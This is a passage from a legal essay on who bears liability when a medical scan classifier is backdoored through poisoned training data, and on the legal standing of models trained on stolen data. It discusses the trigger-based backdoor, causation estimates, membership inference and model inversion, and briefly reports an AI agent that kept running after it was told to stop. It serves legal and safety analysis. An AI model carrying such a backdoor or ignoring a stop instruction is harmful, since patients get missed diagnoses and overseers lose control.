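Here $B$ is the cost of the precaution, $P$ the probability of the harm it would prevent, and $L$ the size of that harm. Suppose that comparing the contractor's files with the originals costs $10,000 and that undetected sabotage would cause $10 million of harm. If the chance of sabotage is 1 in 500, the expected harm is $20,000, so the company should have made the comparison. If the chance is 1 in 2,000, the expected harm is $5,000, and the company was entitled to skip the comparison. Because so few poisonings have been confirmed, neither side could give the jury a well-supported figure for $P$.

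The law professor Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Yale Journal on Regulation, 2026), defends negligence as the main basis for liability when general-purpose AI models cause harm. One proposed reform would help with the missing standard by letting a case go to a jury without further evidence of carelessness if the model's behaviour clearly defies legitimate expectations of safety. Product liability law already has a similar "malfunction" rule. The article uses a program that only diagnoses disease as an example of the older, narrower type of model. The reform would carry over best to cases where such a program misses an unmistakable tumour on a scan, because even a sound classifier could miss a faint one.

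### Is software a product in American law?

If the classifier is a product, the patient may not have to prove carelessness. American law traditionally treats products as physical goods, and courts disagree about whether software counts. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), the Third Circuit held that New Jersey's product liability statute did not cover a statistical model that estimates whether a criminal defendant will miss court or reoffend. That model closely resembles the scan classifier, but the opinion isn't binding precedent.

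Recent chatbot cases point the other way. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), one of the cases Ramakrishnan cites, a mother sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had been using a chatbot app. A federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed over defects in the app's design, rather than the ideas in its conversations. The parents in *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in California in August 2025, make similar claims about ChatGPT. A backdoor in a classifier is easier to separate from ideas than the defects alleged in these cases, because it is a fault in how the software works.

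The patient would then try to argue that the poison is a manufacturing defect, which is a departure from the maker's intended design. A manufacturer is liable for such a defect even if it took all possible care. The company could object that every copy of the classifier matches the version it released, so any fault is in the design, and the patient must usually show that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer. The patient seems to have the better argument, because nobody at the company designed the backdoor, which resembles a contaminated ingredient that has spoiled a whole batch.

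Under *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the maker of a medical device approved through the FDA's most demanding process is largely immune from these claims. Most diagnostic software reaches the market by easier routes, which give its makers much less protection.

### Does the contractor's crime let the company off?

American courts sometimes hold that a third party's crime, especially an unforeseeable one, breaks the causal chain between a defendant's carelessness and the harm. If the company's mistake was failing to check the files the contractor returned, the sabotage had already happened, so it did not come between the mistake and the injury. The company has a better argument if its only mistake was hiring the contractor without checking references, because the sabotage came afterward.

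A stranger who later puts the trigger on a patient's scan commits an intervening crime, but a defendant usually remains responsible if the risk of that crime is what made its conduct careless. For example, a landlord who leaves the front door without a lock can't easily avoid liability by blaming the burglar.

In *Elsroth v. Johnson & Johnson* (1988), a woman had died after taking a Tylenol capsule that somebody had laced with cyanide. The court ruled for the manufacturer because the tampering happened after the capsules had left its control and the packaging was reasonably resistant to tampering. A classifier with a backdoor is different because it was already dangerous when the company sold it.

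Even if the company loses, it may not have to pay everything. In many states, juries divide responsibility among the wrongdoers, and each pays only its own share for at least some kinds of loss. If a jury put 80% of the blame on a contractor with no money, the patient could receive only a fifth of the compensation. Under the EU Directive, by contrast, the patient can recover the full amount from the company.

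### Did the poison cause this patient's error?

Tracing methods may show which training scans influenced an error, but a court has to decide what would have happened without the poison. Suppose a clean classifier would miss 5% of tumours in patients over seventy, and the poison raises this to 8%. If the poison never turns a wrong answer into a right one, the share of missed tumours that it caused is

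$$\frac{0.08-0.05}{0.08} = 37.5\%$$

The poison probably did not cause the classifier to miss a 75-year-old patient's tumour, even though everyone agrees that it made the classifier worse. If a backdoor makes the model miss 98% of tumours on scans with the trigger, the probability that it caused a given miss on such a scan is about 95%.

An expert could get better evidence about one patient by training 20 new classifiers on clean scans, each from a different random starting point, and running each one on the patient's scan. If 19 return "refer", the poison very likely caused the error. If only six do, a clean classifier would probably have missed the tumour too. The test requires the original scans and the company's training program. The Directive's disclosure rules cover existing evidence and documents compiled from it, so they probably don't oblige the company to run the test.

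The patient must also show that the seven months affected the outcome. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor in England had wrongly told a man that a lump was harmless, and the delay in treatment cut his chance of long-term survival from 42% to 25%. The House of Lords rejected his claim because he would probably not have been cured even without the delay. French courts and those in some American states compensate patients for a lost chance, so the result could depend on which court hears the claim. The Directive's presumptions may help the patient prove causation, but the company could rebut them with medical evidence.

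### Should the company pay if it is a victim too?

The case for making the company pay is that it chose the contractor, kept the originals and could have compared the files against them, while the patient could do nothing. The company can also spread the cost across all its customers by raising its prices. In October 2026, as EU lawmakers debated whether to bring back separate AI liability rules, a Green member of the European Parliament compared AI with ordinary goods: "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative" (quoted in Stanciuc (2026), *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

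The company can reply that it was the target of a crime, and that no amount of care would have stopped the best attacks. Strict liability also lets a saboteur do more damage, because a rival who poisons the scans can expect patients' claims to put the company out of business. Ramakrishnan argues that the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks. A company that checks for poisoned data and finds a doubtful result has created evidence against itself.

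The company is a victim of the poisoning, which gives it a good claim against the contractor but is a weak reason to leave the patient with the loss. The company's argument is strongest when no check could have found the poison, because liability then can't encourage better checks. Even then, the company can insure against the risk more easily than a patient can. The objection about investigations is harder to answer, and it supports safety rules that require companies to investigate.

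The separate rules lawmakers were discussing would matter most for claims against people other than the manufacturer. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps this left and the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the AI supply chain.

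### Contracts and insurance

A contract between the company and a supplier cannot reduce what the company owes the patient under the Directive, but it affects who ultimately pays. A company that has paid the patient can try to recover the money from the contractor. If the contractor was an employee of a data firm, the company can also seek the money from that firm, which may have promised to cover losses from bad data. Such firms often limit their liability to the fees they received, which might be €40,000 for a few months of file conversion.

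The Directive also lets a small software firm and a manufacturer agree that the manufacturer will not seek to recover from the firm any compensation it pays. This applies to makers of software components, so a firm that supplies only scans would have to rely on ordinary contract law. Covington notes that the German and Slovak drafts left the rule out, in Germany's case because existing contract law already allowed such agreements.

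Reed Smith advises companies to review their product liability, cyber and professional insurance together. The patient's claim could go uncovered, since cyber policies often exclude bodily injury and some product liability policies exclude losses from cyber attacks. The contractor's own insurance is unlikely to pay, because insurers generally don't cover deliberate wrongdoing.

Suppose a court awards the patient €600,000 and the company has insurance that covers the award, with a deductible of €100,000. The insurer pays the other €500,000 and takes over the claim against the contractor, who has €50,000 in savings. If the insurer recovers and keeps all of that, it bears €450,000 of the loss, the company €100,000 and the contractor €50,000. The company will probably pay a higher premium next year, and the insurer may insist that someone compare the contractor's files with the originals.

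## What is the standing of a model trained on stolen or unlawfully obtained data?

Suppose the contractor leaves the company's scans and labels unaltered but keeps a private copy, trains a rival classifier on it, and sells the classifier to a clinic that doesn't know where the data came from. The company, the contractor and the clinic now each have a model trained on the same scans, but their legal positions are very different.

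If someone steals a company's data, the company's own classifier is as lawful as it was before. The company may have to report a breach, but copying the data gives no one a claim over its model.

"Theft" is a loose word for what the contractor did. In *Oxford v Moss* (1979), an English court held that a student who obtained an exam paper in advance had not stolen the information in it, because confidential information is not property under the law of theft. A court can order the return of a stolen painting, but no general rule entitles the company to the contractor's model. The company has to rely on trade secret and copyright law, and the patients on data protection law.

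### Training sets as trade secrets

US federal law protects information as a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret and it is valuable because others don't know it and can't readily discover it by proper means. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 sets similar conditions. A company's private collection of labelled scans can qualify even though each hospital knows its own scans, because a rival would need years to assemble the same set. If the company had downloaded the scans from a public archive, only its labels and selection might be secret.

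Reasonable measures might include passwords, a confidentiality agreement, and a duty to delete all copies when the job ends, but they don't have to be perfect. In *du Pont v. Christopher* (1970), photographers flew over an unfinished chemical plant to learn a secret process, and a US appeals court did not expect the owner to have roofed the site. A company that sent the contractor an open link with no agreement would have a much weaker case.

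The owner also has to identify the secret. When xAI tried to block a California law that makes developers describe their training data, it argued that details such as sources and dataset sizes were trade secrets. The judge found that xAI relied largely on broad claims, according to Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law*. The law covers only generative AI (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, *Trade Secrets 2026*, 2026), so the scan company would not have to publish anything under it.

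A claim can also fail because the secret is of little use to the defendant. CreateAI, which once developed self-driving trucks, sued a rival founded by its former chief executive over its methods for labelling road images. Brown (2026), in *What happens to a trade secret when technology moves on?*, reports that in September a Texas appeals court upheld the refusal of a temporary injunction. One reason was that CreateAI's networks had needed huge numbers of hand-labelled images, while the rival's newer type of network needed far fewer. The court also relied on problems with secrecy and the lack of irreparable harm. The contractor could not use the same defence, because the contractor trained the same kind of classifier on the scans themselves.

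### Can a court ban the thief's model?

American courts have banned products built with trade secrets. Judge Higginson (2025), in *Computer Sciences v. Tata Consultancy*, describes how Tata used a competitor's source code and manuals to develop insurance software. The trial court awarded $168 million and issued an injunction barring Tata from using the secrets or the version of its software that it developed with them. The Fifth Circuit upheld the award but sent the injunction back for revision.

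The court order closest to a ban on a trained model came in a dispute between Capconvert, a marketing agency, and a former employee. According to Faegre Drinker's *Defendants' AI Agent's Actions Expose Them to Sanctions* (2026), a temporary order barred the employee and his new company from using any bots "developed, trained, or prompted" with Capconvert's confidential data. He said he had told his AI agent to stop, but it kept running, and in July a magistrate judge found that he had violated the order. Under the same terms, a contractor who had trained a classifier on confidential scans could not comply by deleting the scans and keeping the classifier.

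Such early orders are easier to get when they would do the defendant little harm. *a bot maybe accessed a former employer's trade secrets* (2026) quotes the judge who later granted Capconvert a preliminary injunction: "just how much would a preliminary injunction shut down?" The new company had no clients. A court might hesitate longer before shutting down a classifier that hospitals use every day.

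A court usually has to wait until the end of a case to order a model destroyed, because the model is evidence. In a dispute between two data-labelling companies, a California judge barred the defendants from using, disclosing or destroying the disputed data, according to Mealey's *Preliminary Injunction Granted In Trade Secrets Case Between 2 AI Data Platforms* (2026). After a trial, US federal law lets a court order steps to protect a secret, which could include deleting a model. The EU Directive expressly mentions the destruction of "infringing goods", whose design, functioning or production "significantly benefits" from a stolen secret. If a court accepted that software counts as goods, a classifier trained entirely on the company's scans would meet that test, but a model for which the stolen scans were 200 out of a million training examples might not.

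### Proving that the model learned from the stolen scans

The company must first prove that the contractor used its data. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* explains that an outsider can rarely see what went into a model, so courts look for indirect signs. In *WeRide v. Kun Huang* (2019), a new company showed advanced self-driving abilities ten weeks after its founder's associate left WeRide, and an expert said nobody could have developed them independently in that time. In another case, a rival's software had the same odd bugs as the original.

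A poisoned training set could provide similar evidence. If the company's scans contained a backdoor when somebody copied them, the thief's classifier would probably respond to the same bright square, which would be very hard to explain as a coincidence. Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2020) developed a harmless version in *Radioactive data*. They added faint marks to training images and could detect with high confidence that a model had been trained on them, even when only 1% of its training data was marked.

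Suspicion of theft is not enough to sustain a trade secrets claim without evidence of use. xAI accused OpenAI of hiring engineers who had taken xAI's source code. A judge dismissed the case in February 2026 because xAI had described what the engineers did before they joined OpenAI, rather than anything OpenAI did. She dismissed it again in June without allowing xAI to amend its complaint, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).

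### Buyers who did not know

In US law, a buyer who acquires or uses a trade secret is liable only if they knew, or had reason to know, that someone had obtained it improperly. Passively receiving a secret isn't enough for liability under the xAI ruling, as Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler’s Analysis of Legal Gray Areas* describes it. But if the company later sends the buyer proof that the scans were stolen, the buyer can't go on using them innocently.

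The buyer's legal position depends on whether it bought the scans or the finished classifier. In *Silvaco v. Intel* (2010), Intel had bought software that its maker had allegedly built with stolen source code. The California court compared Intel to someone who eats a pie baked from a stolen recipe, which is not using the recipe, even if the diner has heard about the theft. On that reasoning, the clinic could keep running the classifier, but a firm that bought the scans and trained its own model would be using the stolen data.

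The EU Directive is stricter with businesses that sell the product. A business that makes, sells or imports infringing goods acts unlawfully once it knows, or ought to know, where they came from. This rule doesn't cover the clinic, which only uses the classifier. A reseller that acted innocently at first can ask to pay compensation instead of withdrawing the product, if withdrawal would cause it disproportionate harm and money would reasonably satisfy the owner. US courts can likewise allow continued use in return for a royalty, but only in exceptional circumstances.

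### Is the model itself an unlawful copy?

Copyright law usually forbids making copies of a work, whether or not the work is secret. If a trained model counts as a copy of its training data, then everyone who duplicates the model may infringe, including a clinic that installs software containing it. In November 2025, two European courts considered whether a model is such a copy and, a week apart, reached different conclusions.

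Getty Images sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion, an image-generating model. Getty couldn't prove that the training took place in Britain, so it argued that importing the finished model was unlawful. British law bans importing an "infringing copy", which includes an article that would have infringed copyright if made in the UK. Slaughter and May's *High Court grants Getty permission to appeal* notes that Getty did not claim that the model contained its photographs. Getty argued that the definition doesn't require an article to contain a copy. The High Court rejected this argument and held that the model "has never consisted of or contained a copy" of Getty's works, according to Sidley's *UK first copyright vs AI decision* (2025).

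The judge let Getty appeal, saying in *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* that "the minds of reasonable lawyers may differ" on the point. The appeal reached the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

In Munich, GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI over song lyrics that ChatGPT could reproduce from ordinary prompts. The court concluded that the lyrics were "reproducibly fixed in the models" (Taylor Wessing's translation) and did not think it mattered how the model stored them. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*, adds that the exception for text and data mining covered copying the lyrics to prepare the training set but not the training itself.

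The Munich ruling does not necessarily require OpenAI to destroy its models. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* suggests that OpenAI might comply by filtering outputs, buying licences, or retraining later versions. OpenAI appealed in December 2025, according to MME (2026), and no decision on the appeal has been widely reported.

The rulings conflict less than they seem to, because GEMA showed that the model would reproduce the lyrics, while Getty never argued that the model contained its photographs. The contractor's classifier returns only "refer" or "do not refer", so it would probably not be a copy of the scans under either ruling. But some types of classifier literally contain copies of scans. One that copies the label of the nearest training example has to keep all its examples, and some support vector machines keep the ones closest to the boundary.

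The scans may not have copyright protection. The US Copyright Office won't register X-rays or other medical imaging, according to its manual, because they lack a human author. Siva Kumar and colleagues note in *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* that American copyright doesn't protect facts, however costly they were to collect, though it may protect their arrangement. A list of diagnoses therefore has little protection.

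### What the ROSS ruling and the Anthropic settlement leave open

The American case closest to the contractor's involves ROSS, a start-up that built a legal search engine to compete with Westlaw. ROSS trained it by supervised learning on about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and several passages from court opinions labelled "great", "good", "topical" or "irrelevant". The memo writers had based many of the questions on Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of legal points. In September 2026 Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), writing for the Third Circuit in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that ROSS's use of them was not fair use. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*, this was the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can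 be fair use.

The ruling helps a company whose competitor trains on its copyrighted labels or descriptions. But the appeal concerned only originality and fair use, so the court did not have to decide whether the trained model was itself an infringing copy or what should happen to it.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), a California judge found that training language models on books was "highly transformative", which favoured fair use. The judge also found that this did not excuse building a permanent library of pirated books. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* (2026) summarises the result as "Fair use doesn't sanitize unlawful data sourcing." Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, and a court gave final approval in July 2026, according to The Rio Times's *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). The settlement requires Anthropic to destroy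 the pirated files but lets it keep its models.

US copyright law allows judges to order the destruction of infringing copies and of articles that can be used to reproduce them. A model that reproduces whole songs might fit that description, but a chest-scan classifier almost certainly would not.

### Personal data in the parameters

Patients may have rights that the company lacks. Veale, Binns and Edwards (2018), in *Algorithms that Remember*, argue that some models are themselves personal data under the GDPR. Their argument relies on two kinds of attack. In model inversion, an attacker uses a model's outputs to reconstruct features of its training data, such as a blurred face from a face-recognition system. In membership inference, an attacker works out whether a particular person's record was in the training set. If a classifier was trained only on cancer patients, this would reveal the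 person's diagnosis. Veale and colleagues compare vulnerable models to pseudonymised data, which contains no names but can still be linked to a person. If they are right, patients could request access to the model or its erasure, as well as deletion of their scans.

Regulators have disagreed about whether models trained on personal data still contain it. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that large language models do not store personal data. That December, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, took a middle position in Opinion 28/2024. It said that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if people are very unlikely to be able to extract that data from it or obtain it through queries, by any means they might reasonably use. Authorities have to decide this case by case.

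The Board then considered models that a developer had built by processing personal data unlawfully:

- If the same developer uses the model and it still contains personal data, the authority has to assess how far the original breach affects the later use.
- If another organisation uses such a model, it should have made an appropriate check that the developer did not build it unlawfully. A clinic that asked where the scans came from, and whether any court or authority had found a breach, would be in a better position than one that asked nothing.
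- If the developer has made the model truly anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to its operation, so the original breach should not make later use unlawful.

The third case is awkward because the contractor might be able to keep the classifier despite having had no right to the scans. The contractor could still face a fine for the training. The Board also says that an authority may order the erasure of an unlawful dataset or the model itself, where that is proportionate.

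De-identifying personal data before sharing it to train a model can prevent a breach of privacy law. In 2025 Australia's privacy commissioner closed an inquiry into I-MED, a radiology company that had given patients' scans to a developer of diagnostic AI without asking the patients. The commissioner found that I-MED had de-identified the scans well enough that they were no longer personal information.

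### Orders to delete a model

The US Federal Trade Commission has gone further than most regulators. Since 2019 it has required several companies to destroy models or algorithms as well as the data behind them. These are some of the main orders:

| Company and year | What the FTC said it did | What it had to destroy, besides data |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica, 2019 | Deceived Facebook users to collect their data | Algorithms or equations that came even partly from the data |
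| Everalbum, 2021 | Misled users of a photo app about face recognition and kept photos from closed accounts | Face-recognition models developed with users' photos or videos |
| WW International and Kurbo, 2022 | Collected children's data through a diet app without their parents' permission | Models or algorithms developed with that data |
| Edmodo, 2023 | Collected pupils' data without proper permission | Models or algorithms developed with that data |
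| Ring, 2023 | Let staff view customers' private videos and used videos to train algorithms without consent | Models and algorithms derived from videos it had reviewed unlawfully |
| Rite Aid, 2023 | Ran a face-recognition system that wrongly flagged shoppers as thieves | Algorithms developed with images from the system |
| Avast, 2024 | Sold browsing data after promising to protect privacy | Products or algorithms derived from that data |

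Rebecca Slaughter, then an FTC commissioner, argued in *Algorithms and Economic Justice* (2021) that a company that collects data illegally should not profit from the data or from any algorithm built with it. Deleting only the data would be a slight penalty, because the trained model no longer needs it. A fine may not deter a company whose model is worth more than the fine.

One objection to destroying the model is that the remedy can be out of proportion to the wrong. An order that covers any model built "in part" with unlawful data could destroy a classifier trained on a million lawful scans and ten unlawful ones. If the classifier is good, patients would lose its benefits too. Li (2022), in *Algorithmic Destruction*, accepts that deleting data alone leaves its influence in the model, but warns that destroying models could hurt small start-ups more than large firms, which can afford to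 train again.

The company could use machine unlearning to remove the influence of the ten scans and keep the rest of what the model learned, which seems a fair compromise. Pawelczyk and colleagues found that unlearning can leave traces that the usual test misses, so a regulator that accepted it would need a better test.

The FTC's legal power to impose these orders is also less certain than the list suggests. Nearly all of them were settlements, so no court had to decide whether the FTC could have imposed them. Cambridge Analytica did not settle, but it had gone bankrupt and did not contest the case. The orders bind only the named company and those acting with it, so an innocent clinic with its own copy of the model would not normally have to delete it. However, the FTC did require Rite Aid to tell third parties to delete the images it had shared with them and anything built from those images.

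### Does any of this apply to a poisoned model?

If the company held its scans lawfully and the contractor poisoned them, most of these rules don't apply to the classifier. The model contains nobody else's trade secrets, and the contractor gains no copyright claim by adding a bright square. Under the GDPR, a contractor who alters patients' scans against the company's instructions becomes legally responsible for that processing. A data protection authority might fine the company for poor security, but that probably wouldn't make the company's own use of the scans for training unlawful. The company still has to withdraw the classifier under the device rules because it is unsafe.

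Rite Aid is the best precedent for a broader view. The FTC complained largely that Rite Aid's system made harmful mistakes and that the company had failed to test it properly. A company that knew about a backdoor and kept selling the classifier might face a similar demand to destroy it, although the Rite Aid order covered only products developed from images the system had collected.

The two problems can also occur together. Suppose the contractor made the poison from scans copied without permission from another hospital and slipped it into the company's training set. The company would have a corrupted model and would be using someone else's data, though innocently until it discovered where the scans came from. Retraining from scratch on the company's own original scans would fix both problems.
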